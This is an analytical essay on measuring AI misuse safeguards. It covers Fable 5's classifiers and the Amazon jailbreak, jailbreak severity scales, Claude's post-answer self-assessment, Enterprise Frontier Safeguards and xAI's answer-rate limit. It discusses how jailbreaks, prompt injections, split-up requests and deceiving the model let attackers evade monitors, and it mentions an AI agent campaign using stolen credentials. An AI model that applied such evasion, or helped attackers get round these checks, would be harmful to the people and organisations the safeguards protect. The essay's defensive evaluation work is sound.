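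| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow; any blocks are likely to be false positives |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained would count as low-risk dual use, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. The code demonstrating an exploit is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet it described everything in Amazon's report as routine defensive work. By the July list, the classifiers should apparently have stopped that output, even though every other model Anthropic tested could produce it.

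The categories also affect the false positive rate. Suppose Fable 5 receives 1,000 benign cyber requests and blocks 50, and receives 100 low-risk dual-use requests and blocks 60. The false positive rate is 5% if only the benign requests count as harmless, but 10% if both groups do. Anthropic would prefer to allow many of the requests in its safety margin, so the higher figure better reflects the burden on users.

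### What the 99% figure covers

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases might yield information too vague to help an attacker. It also acknowledged that the classifier flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

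Anthropic gave no number for the extra false alarms. It also didn't say how many attempts the 99% figure was based on, or how varied they were. Supporting a claim of 99% takes about 300 independent attempts without a miss.

The figure measures recall on one known technique, after training aimed at that technique. Results on other techniques could be much worse, as Peng and colleagues found when they altered the attacks that a filter had been retrained to stop. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June and that expert researchers were still looking. This is some evidence about other techniques, but Anthropic did not say how many hours the researchers had spent.

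A test that lets attackers choose their own methods would be more informative. In July, FAR.AI, the research organisation that had tested ChatGPT agent, adopted a broader measure, which is how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models on this measure under identical conditions. A block rate for one technique can't be converted into such a cost, because an attacker who fails with that technique can try another.

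CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the phrase to CAISI, but the wording comes from Anthropic's announcement, which included no CAISI test results. If Anthropic reported the conclusion accurately, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed, so the conclusion gives little indication of how much the new classifier improved them.

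By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier mainly blocks work that was not dangerous, and it causes ordinary programmers some inconvenience. Its clearest benefit may have been helping to end the suspension. A company may have good reason to fix a bypass it believes is harmless if the government disagrees, but the resulting rise in the block rate does not mean that risk fell by the same amount.

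### Sessions and requests

Anthropic said that fallback occurred in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that fell back could be much smaller. If every session had 20 requests and exactly 5% of sessions included a fallback, the share of requests could range from 0.25%, if each affected session had one fallback, to 5%, if every request in those sessions fell back. The true figure might well be above the minimum, because someone studying immunology is likely to ask several questions about it in a row.

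Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of queries, one-fifth of the 0.25% minimum. The two systems covered different subjects, though, and "under 5%" may mean considerably less than 5%. Both figures may include some requests that were rightly flagged.

If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, Anthropic could still truthfully report a rate under 5%.

A self-published test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found this kind of pattern. It used 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public collection of exam questions for testing language models. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120.

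| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses detect chemicals. In the test, flags on virology and computer security questions counted as expected, although these questions also came from ordinary exams.

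The 36% block rate depends almost entirely on the choice of subjects. The rate was 72% in the four subjects with any blocks and zero in the other four. Half the test questions came from the affected subjects, but most users rarely ask about them. If those subjects made up 2% of someone's questions, about 1.4% of that person's questions would be blocked. The test result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions.

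With only 15 questions per subject, the rates for individual subjects are rough. If the 15 biology questions are independent and representative, the true rate for such questions is probably above 82%. The apparent difference between biology and virology is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. No computer security questions were blocked, but programmers may still have had trouble, because exam questions about security concepts are very different from requests to debug a program.

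The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a blocked question produced an error message about the usage policy instead of the intended fallback answer from Opus 4.8. When one program manages several copies of the model, a single error can stop the whole job. Two products with the same false positive rate can therefore cause very different amounts of disruption.

### The August biology update

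Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) confirmed that the model had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's assessments suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. The company judged that a narrower classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months, so it released the model with a very broad one and kept working on the classifier.

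Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now get more answers about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

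The 85% figure is a reduction in the number of fallbacks, so it can't be converted into a false positive rate without knowing how many harmless biology questions users asked. Anthropic also didn't publish a false negative rate with the update. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

Without a false negative rate, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier got better at separating harmless questions from dangerous ones or became more permissive. Suppose that, before the update, 1,000 fallbacks included 100 requests that Anthropic wanted to stop. An 85% reduction would leave 150 fallbacks, which could include all 100 of those requests or only a few.

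| | Fallbacks | Requests correctly stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Better classifier | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| More permissive classifier | 150 | 60 | 90 |

The second replacement misses 40 requests that the old classifier caught, but the headline figure is the same. If Anthropic's new classifier still catches everything the old one correctly caught, at most 15% of the old fallbacks were correct. In that case, most biology users who saw a fallback at launch would have been asking something harmless.

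Anthropic published a block rate for one attack with its June update, but no measure of the added false alarms. In August, it published how much fallbacks fell but no measure of missed attacks, so outsiders can't work out what either update gained and lost.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the model that answers instead. By August, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 rather than the older Opus 4.8 used at launch, so users probably lost less when the classifier was wrong. Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers, which use the same kind of cascade as the system on Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that these classifiers trigger a fallback less often than Fable 5's.

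### Grading a jailbreak by its severity

Anthropic and the government had no common standard for deciding how much Amazon's finding mattered. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in July published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

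Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
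- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential scores zero.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer could not fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous in combination with others.

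Assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbroken model that found it then would get a severe rating. The same finding today would get CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

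By the same rule, Amazon's bypass would presumably be CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything in the report, though the government had treated it as a national security threat. A shared scale would at least have made clear why the two sides disagreed, because they could have argued over the score for capability gain and tested more models to settle it.

Grading jailbreaks by severity changes which ones count as misses. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 techniques and 30 get past the classifiers. Of those, 27 provide nothing new and are rated CJS-0, two are rated low and one is rated high. The raw miss rate is 3%, but only 0.1% of the techniques produced a high-severity jailbreak. If only 20 of the 1,000 techniques were aimed at something that could have been rated high, however, the high-severity miss rate for those is one in 20, or 5%. A developer that reports misses by severity therefore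 also needs to report how many serious attacks it tested.

Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's capability gain may fall to zero when a competitor releases a model that can do the same work, even if the classifier hasn't improved. The developer's record of serious misses would then look better, although attackers had more options than before. If several companies release models that can all do something dangerous, each can cite the others' models and score its own jailbreak as harmless. The rule is sensible for deciding which weakness to fix first, since fixing one model does little when attackers can use another. It is less useful for measuring whether attackers are getting more help from AI overall.

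In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of what they report, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. A common severity scale gives researchers better grounds to challenge a low score, but a company that scores jailbreaks of its own model still has an interest in the result.

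### Promises about response time

Anthropic plans to use the severity levels to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe class, it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic also announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

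This commitment comes closer to a service-level objective for response time than a general promise to keep improving. However, the response time is counted only from when Anthropic confirms the severity, and the company set no limit on how long confirmation may take. If a report arrived on Saturday and staff confirmed its severity on Wednesday, starting a fix that Wednesday would still meet the commitment. A fuller objective would limit both the time from report to confirmation and the time from confirmation to a working fix. The announcement gave no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

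Round-the-clock monitoring of reports also depends on people submitting them. It misses jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, so developers also monitor accounts and traffic after an exchange.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the appropriate officials and share new safeguards so that the government could test them independently. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it offered earlier access to the safeguards so that government testers could look for a bypass before the public release. These promises had no deadlines either.

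### From Anthropic's draft to an industry framework

Techzine doubted that companies would widely adopt the scale. OpenAI was not among the partners named in the announcement, and Chinese developers had little reason to follow an American framework. Techzine also worried that Anthropic was writing rules the rest of the industry might have to follow.

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, had taken up the idea and released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks and asked for comments by 21 December.

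Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores that closely match Anthropic's axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each runs from zero to three. A capability gain of three means the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as a model without safeguards. A scope of three means the technique works on at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign. The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical.

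The Forum kept the moving baseline and made capability gain the most important score, which limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. It also stressed that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still handle it through their usual policies and security ratings. That addresses part of the problem with the baseline, because a jailbreak that offers nothing new would still get attention.

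Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that one came from the other. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, so a connection is plausible. In early December the framework was still open for comment, and the Forum had advised against relying on it in the meantime.

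## Anthropic's self-assessment and the queue of alerts

Misuse has to be noticed before its severity can be graded. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Anthropic can notice more of it by having Claude give a preliminary judgement of each conversation as soon as it has answered. According to Business Today, this system has run since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic worldwide, and it works on every Claude model released since Fable 5.

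### An assessment after every answer

Once Claude has responded, the system adds a short instruction asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude's reply covers five points:

- whether the user may be asking for something harmful, for example something that Anthropic's rules forbid
- the type of harm, if there is any
- a priority score, which tells reviewers how urgent the case is
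- whether Claude turned the request down
- a reason for the verdict, in one sentence

The user does not see the assessment. It can raise an alert for later review but doesn't block anything, and Anthropic's real-time safeguards run alongside it. Knowing whether Claude refused helps reviewers decide which alerts to open first, because a request Claude answered may already have led to harm.

The assessment takes little compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model computes a set of numbers for each token it reads and reuses them when it processes later tokens. The server keeps these numbers in memory, in the KV cache. If a conversation is 20,000 tokens long, a separate classifier has to read all of it, while Claude only has to read the new instruction and write a few tokens. If the instruction and answer total 50 tokens, the classifier would have to use roughly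 400 times less compute per token to match Claude.

*অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, says the assessment adds ten tokens and less than 2% more compute. Ten tokens are too few for a sentence of explanation, so most conversations presumably get only a brief all-clear. The report compares this with about 24% more compute for Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which matches the figure for the first Constitutional Classifiers. That comparison is out of date, since Anthropic's probe cascade of January 2026 added only about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Self-assessment therefore doesn't clearly use less compute than Anthropic's newer classifiers, but it covers far more kinds of harm than the cascade, which was built to block CBRN weapons.

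Anthropic tested this breadth by leaving examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data. According to Prothom Alo, Claude still detected 90% of those threats. This is encouraging for harms that nobody has written a rule about, but Claude had surely read about fraud and hacking in its general training, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of misuse that are new to everyone.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

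Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier, a language model that judges conversations by following written instructions. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Most of the conversations it missed were therefore lower-priority. If one in five of the stronger classifier's flags were high-priority, self-assessment would have flagged 74% of the lower-priority ones.

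The 78% is the share of another detector's flags that self-assessment reproduces. Prothom Alo and the Indian news site ABP Live both present it as the share of harmful conversations that the system catches, but it equals that share (recall) only under certain assumptions.

Suppose everything the stronger classifier flags is harmful, and it flags 80% of harmful conversations. Of 1,000 harmful conversations, it flags 800, and self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. Self-assessment's true recall then depends on how many of the other 200 it flags.

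| Share of the 200 that self-assessment flags | Harmful conversations flagged | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 624 | 62.4% |
| Half | 724 | 72.4% |
| 78% | 780 | 78.0% |
| All | 824 | 82.4% |

True recall is 78% only if self-assessment catches the same share of the conversations that the stronger classifier missed as of those it caught. Both detectors are language models reading the same text, so they will often miss the same conversations, which would put true recall below 78%. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify, so it must catch some of what other detectors miss.

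The range of possible recall widens if the stronger classifier also raises false alarms. Suppose it flags the same 800 harmful conversations and 800 harmless ones, which could easily happen when harm is rare. Self-assessment flags 78% of these 1,600, or 1,248. Its recall could be as low as 44.8%, if it flags all 800 harmless conversations, only 448 harmful ones, and none of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed. It could be as high as 100%, if it flags every harmful conversation. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the 78% agreement rate.

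The 1% false positive rate may have a similar problem. If Anthropic counted a flag as false whenever the stronger classifier disagreed, some of the "false" alarms were real misuse, and the actual false positive rate is below 1%. To check, reviewers would have to read the conversations that only self-assessment flagged. To find out how much harm both detectors missed, they would also have to read conversations that neither flagged, nearly all of which would be harmless.

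### When the attacker has already fooled the model

The software developer O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on a model's report of an exchange in which it may already have been deceived. If an attacker has persuaded Claude that he is a vaccine researcher, Claude may still believe it when assessing whether the conversation was safe. A small moderation model understands less of the context, but a jailbreak aimed at Claude has not worked on the smaller model.

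Some evidence suggests that asking again helps, since the models that Mariaccia and colleagues tested often classified requests as harmful even when they would answer them. Self-assessment also comes after the answer, so Claude can consider what it produced as well as what the user claimed to want. But the tested models judged prompts in a separate call, not in a conversation where an attacker had already persuaded them.

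Anthropic tested the objection more directly in an internal cybersecurity test with simulated attackers. ABP Live reports that attackers fooled the system in 54% of cases when self-assessment was the only safeguard. Self-assessment did considerably better than no safeguard, so the jailbreaks evidently did not disable it altogether, but it was weaker than blocking in real time.

ABP Live does not define a successful attack. Self-assessment cannot stop an answer, so an attack presumably succeeded if it obtained harmful help without raising a flag. When self-assessment flagged an attack, the attacker would still have had the answer, and the operator could only have acted afterwards. A real-time blocker withholds the answer when it detects an attack, so the same success rate is worse for the operator when the safeguard only raises alerts.

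Business Today also reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to bypass the safeguards. The 78% figure comes from comparing two detectors' verdicts on conversations, while the 54% figure comes from people or programs trying to avoid detection. O’Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment, for subtle misuse over several turns, and fixed controls that no prompt can override.

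### Which alerts people read

A 1% false positive rate is 20 times the share of queries that Anthropic's blocking classifiers flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An operator can accept more false alarms from self-assessment because they don't interrupt anyone's work, but they still take reviewers' time. On a million harmless conversations, a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alerts. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour workdays.

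Claude makes a new assessment after every response, so the chance of a false flag is higher for a whole conversation than for a single response. If each response carried an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a harmless conversation with 20 responses would have an 18% chance of getting at least one. Among a million such conversations, about 182,000 would produce false alerts.

Few companies could read everything in such a queue, so the priority score determines which alerts people see. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, including 100 that are high-priority, and its staff can read 500 alerts a day. If the agreement rates were true recall, self-assessment would flag 780 harmful conversations, including 94 of the high-priority ones, along with 9,990 harmless ones.

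| How staff choose the 500 alerts | High-priority conversations they read |
|---|---|
| At random from all 10,770 | About 4 of 100 |
| From a top group with the 94 serious cases and 20% of the false alarms | About 22 of 100 |
| From a top group with the 94 serious cases and 5% of the false alarms | About 79 of 100 |

The detector's recall on high-priority conversations is 94% in every row, but the rows differ in how well the priority score separates serious cases from false alarms. An attacker whose conversation is flagged may still escape review if it gets a low priority score. A test of the whole system would therefore measure what share of serious cases a person opens, and how soon.

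Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data services, reviewed a similar queue. Its paper *Beyond the Prompt* describes a detector that reads the full sequence of an AI agent's actions to find cyber misuse. Staff checked 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's internal data.

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| Needed more context | 26 |
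| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Precision was 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections. Even at five minutes a session, the staff would have spent almost two and a half hours for each confirmed case. They probably spent much longer, because they checked the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome. Snowflake's staff use its systems for legitimate security work, so precision may be different on public traffic. Reviewers read only flagged sessions, so recall can't be estimated from the results.

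Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake found that the detector's confidence was a poor substitute for context. Claude's priority scores could have the same weakness, since a conversation rarely contains proof that the user has permission to test a computer system.

### Misuse found in live traffic

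The largest published discovery, reported by Prothom Alo and ABP Live, is that in August alone, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 incidents involving child sexual abuse that were linked to one customer. Both outlets say Anthropic reported the incidents to the authorities.

This is strong evidence that the system can find serious, large-scale misuse. But the 100,000 alerts amount to a single discovery, so they can't be used to estimate recall. They also show why a queue needs to group alerts by account. Reading them separately at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, while a reviewer could recognise the pattern from a small sample.

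ABP Live says that Anthropic reported the incidents immediately, but doesn't give the time from the first alert to the report or to any action against the customer. If the incidents were spread evenly over August, there were more than 3,200 a day, and acting on the first day's alerts instead of waiting until the end of the month would have prevented most of them. The total doesn't show how quickly Anthropic responded, because a fast response to a very busy customer could produce the same number as a slow response to a steadier one.

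Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) describes other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. These disruptions can't be credited to self-assessment, because the period began six months before the system did and all but one of the cases involved models other than Fable and the Mythos class.

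Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has also helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. This may be as valuable as the alerts, because a confirmed miss can become training data for a classifier that blocks. But this training would also make the two layers less independent, since a classifier trained on Claude's assessments may come to miss the same things Claude does.

### Patterns across many requests

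Self-assessment covers a single conversation, but an attacker can split an operation across many. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites this operation as an example of attacks in which each request can look harmless.

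Combining weak evidence can expose such an attack. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that the account is an attacker's from 0.01% to 0.03%. Ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to about 86%.

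But requests from one account are seldom independent. A company's own security testers might send all ten for a legitimate reason, so the real chance would be lower than 86%. Stolen credentials are harder still to detect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, and the theft shows only in changes to the account's behaviour.

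Finding these patterns requires stored conversations. Many businesses had used Anthropic's models under zero data retention, which meant that Anthropic screened each exchange and then discarded it. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models in June 2026 and began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, by Bloomberg's Metz, reports that the company had predicted the policy would be unpopular and could harm its business. Banks and other regulated firms could not easily let another company hold their confidential data.

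Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced in September and opened as a public beta on 23 November. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that, in the meantime, eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. That solved their privacy problem, but the older safeguards for such accounts screened only individual requests, so Anthropic accepted weaker detection of long-running attacks on those accounts until EFS was ready.

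### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Under EFS, a customer's data and alerts move through the following steps.

1. The customer stores encrypted safety records in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys. The records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning.
2. Automated software scans the stored records for patterns across requests. Metz reports that it does this in occasional 15-minute scans.
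3. If the software finds a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case, which lists details such as the kind of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The case contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the case, investigates and decides how to respond.
5. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff can't read the conversations.

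Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The stored safety records may not be enough for this review, because the customer's own staff cannot read them directly, according to the documentation described in Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Reviewers would presumably have to use the identifiers to find the conversations in the company's other logs, so a company with poor logs may get alerts it can't investigate.

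How long records are kept also limits what the scans can find. When Anthropic announced EFS, Help Net Security noted that the company did not say what period the monitoring covered. The monitoring could search at most the 30 days of stored data. If opening a case required five related requests, an attacker who sent one every eight days would never reach five within that period.

Exame reports that EFS applies to requests sent through Anthropic's Messages API, the usual way programs use Claude. It does not automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch job results and Claude Managed Agents sessions. A customer that wants to know what share of its traffic gets this monitoring has to count those features separately.

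### Who is responsible for response time

Help Net Security observes that with EFS the customer has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic told customers that it had heard from many of them that "the person doing that review needs to be one of their own". Besides privacy, there is a good practical reason for this, which is that customers can more easily check whether someone was authorised. Snowflake's reviewers needed evidence of authorisation to tell real misuse from ordinary security work, and a bank's security team can find out whether a colleague had permission far more easily than Anthropic can.

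The total time from misuse to action now has parts that different organisations control:

response time = time until a scan finds the pattern + time until someone opens the case + time to investigate + time to act

The provider can shorten only the time until detection, and the customer controls the time from detection to response. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards in Anthropic's place. If a case arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and the customer's security team next checks its queue at 9 a.m. on Monday, the attacker has 63 hours. A customer with overnight staff might open the same case in ten minutes. Anthropic could therefore meet a strict detection target while misuse continued for days, so a target for the whole response would have to bind the customer too.

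Anthropic also needs its customers' help to measure accuracy, because its staff cannot read the flagged conversations and must rely on customers' reports of which cases were real. Suppose 100 flagged cases include 20 real threats, and busy customers dismiss 10 of the real threats without investigating. Measured precision would then be 10% instead of 20%, and raising the threshold in response would make the detector miss more attacks. Planted test cases would let customers check both the detector and their own staff.

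The arrangement works better when the customer is the victim, as when someone steals its credentials, than when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If the customer behind August's 100,000 incidents had been using EFS, the Safety Case would have gone to that customer. Anthropic would also have received an alert and could have asked for an explanation, but its staff could not have read the conversations to check the answer.

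## Two ways to set a target: a fixed answer rate and a risk model

A developer can also set a limit on how often its model gives harmful answers. In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, said it would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In May 2025, a group that included AISI researchers proposed instead setting a limit on expected harm, then testing whether the safeguards are hard enough to evade to keep expected harm within that limit.

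### xAI's 1-in-20 limit

xAI (2025) published the limit in its *Risk Management Framework*, which requires "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries belong to an internal test set that xAI built with SecureBio, the nonprofit that later tested GPT-6 Astra. xAI restricts detailed help with certain critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Its filters look for those topics and return a short refusal when they find one.

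The limit lasted about ten months. xAI (2025) repeated it in December in a successor document, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, but xAI (2026) left it out of the version that took effect on 30 June. In the new version, xAI promises acceptance criteria with a margin of safety and a final decision based on an overall judgement of the evidence, but gives no numerical threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which xAI wrote the December framework to comply with, doesn't seem to have required a numerical target. The Act defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in losses). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also appears to set no numerical detection target. xAI used the Code's terms in its June framework without giving any rate, although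 one company's document doesn't prove what the Code requires.

### The error rates in xAI's model cards

The limit applies to the whole system, so a harmful question counts towards it only if it gets past the filter and the model then answers it. xAI has published more about the model than about the filter. The table draws on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

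| Model | Harmful questions the filter missed | Harmful questions answered, no jailbreak | Answered with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | not given | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Biology 3%, chemistry 0% | 5% to 7% | 0% to 2% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | not given | 0% | 0% to 2% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | not given | 0.93% | 0.04% to 3.9% |

When testers added prompt injections, which are instructions meant to manipulate the system, the Grok 4.1 filter missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. These rates alone don't show that the system broke the 5% limit, because the model would also have had to answer enough of the questions that got through. For biology, it would have had to answer at least a quarter of them.

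The 5% to 7% for Grok 4.1 doesn't show a breach either, because those questions covered many kinds of crime and the limit applies only to restricted biology and chemistry. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI also found that its earlier cards had mistakenly scored only English questions, so part of the apparent rise from Grok 4 may come from adding five other languages.

None of the four cards identifies a reported answer rate as the one the limit refers to. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made this complaint soon after the framework appeared. xAI published the closest figures in August 2026, after dropping the limit, reporting that Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous questions in the company's own biology and chemistry tests.

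### How many refusals would support the limit

By the earlier calculation for tests without failures, a tester needs 59 independent restricted questions, all refused, to be 95% confident that the answer rate is below 5%. If the system answers one question, the tester needs 93, and if it answers two, 124. If the system answers 3% of questions, the rate at which Grok 4.1's filter missed biology questions, the tester needs about 340 to show that the rate is below 5%. If it answers three questions in a test of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 7.6%.

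xAI didn't publish the size of its biology and chemistry tests. Grok 4.5, the previous model, refused 96.7% of the dangerous chemistry questions, which is what 29 refusals out of 30 would give. The chemistry test could therefore have had as few as 30 dangerous questions, although larger tests could produce the same percentage. Thirty refusals without a miss would leave an upper bound of about 9.5%, so even a score of 100% might not have been enough to confirm the old limit.

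### What a fixed rate can and cannot settle

A fixed rate leaves little room for argument, which is its main advantage. If an auditor ran the agreed questions and the system answered 8% of a large set, the developer could not call that acceptable on balance. Checking xAI's rate this way would have required access to its internal questions, but xAI could have given an auditor that access without publishing them. With a fixed rate, the developer also commits to the number before seeing the result, which Anthropic didn't do for its classifiers' refusal rate on live traffic.

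The answer rate depends heavily on which questions are in the set. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI never said whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of the jailbreak attacks in xAI's standard collection and 3.9% of those in the public StrongREJECT collection. In another internal test, it refused 90.7% of the most severe dual-use biology questions and so presumably answered about 9%. That is nearly twice the old limit, but xAI ran most of its biology tests without production safeguards, and xAI might not have classed those questions as restricted.

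In an outside test with harder questions, LatchBio, a biology software company, found that Grok 4.6 was the only model to score above 50% both at refusing dangerous requests and at answering routine ones. xAI publicised the result and said that the dangerous requests included disguised ones. Scoring above 50% on both is good compared with the other models, but it is far from a guarantee of 95%.

An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. Suppose nine of the set's 200 questions are about the same step, and the system answers those nine and refuses the rest. Its answer rate is 4.5%, so it meets the limit while giving full help with that step. A separate limit for each step would prevent this but would need at least 59 questions per step.

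Like the resilience gap, the limit ignores false alarms. xAI's test set included benign questions, but the company set no maximum for refusing them.

A more basic problem is that attackers can retry. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45.

How much retrying delays an attacker depends on what happens after each refusal. At a 5% success rate, he needs an average of 20 attempts per answer. If each attempt takes five minutes and nobody acts on the refusals, an answer takes him 100 minutes. If the developer closes his account after every ten refusals and he needs five days to open another, the 19 refusals delay him by about nine and a half days. These figures are invented, but they show that the same answer rate can mean a minor nuisance or a serious obstacle.

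### From red-team effort to expected harm

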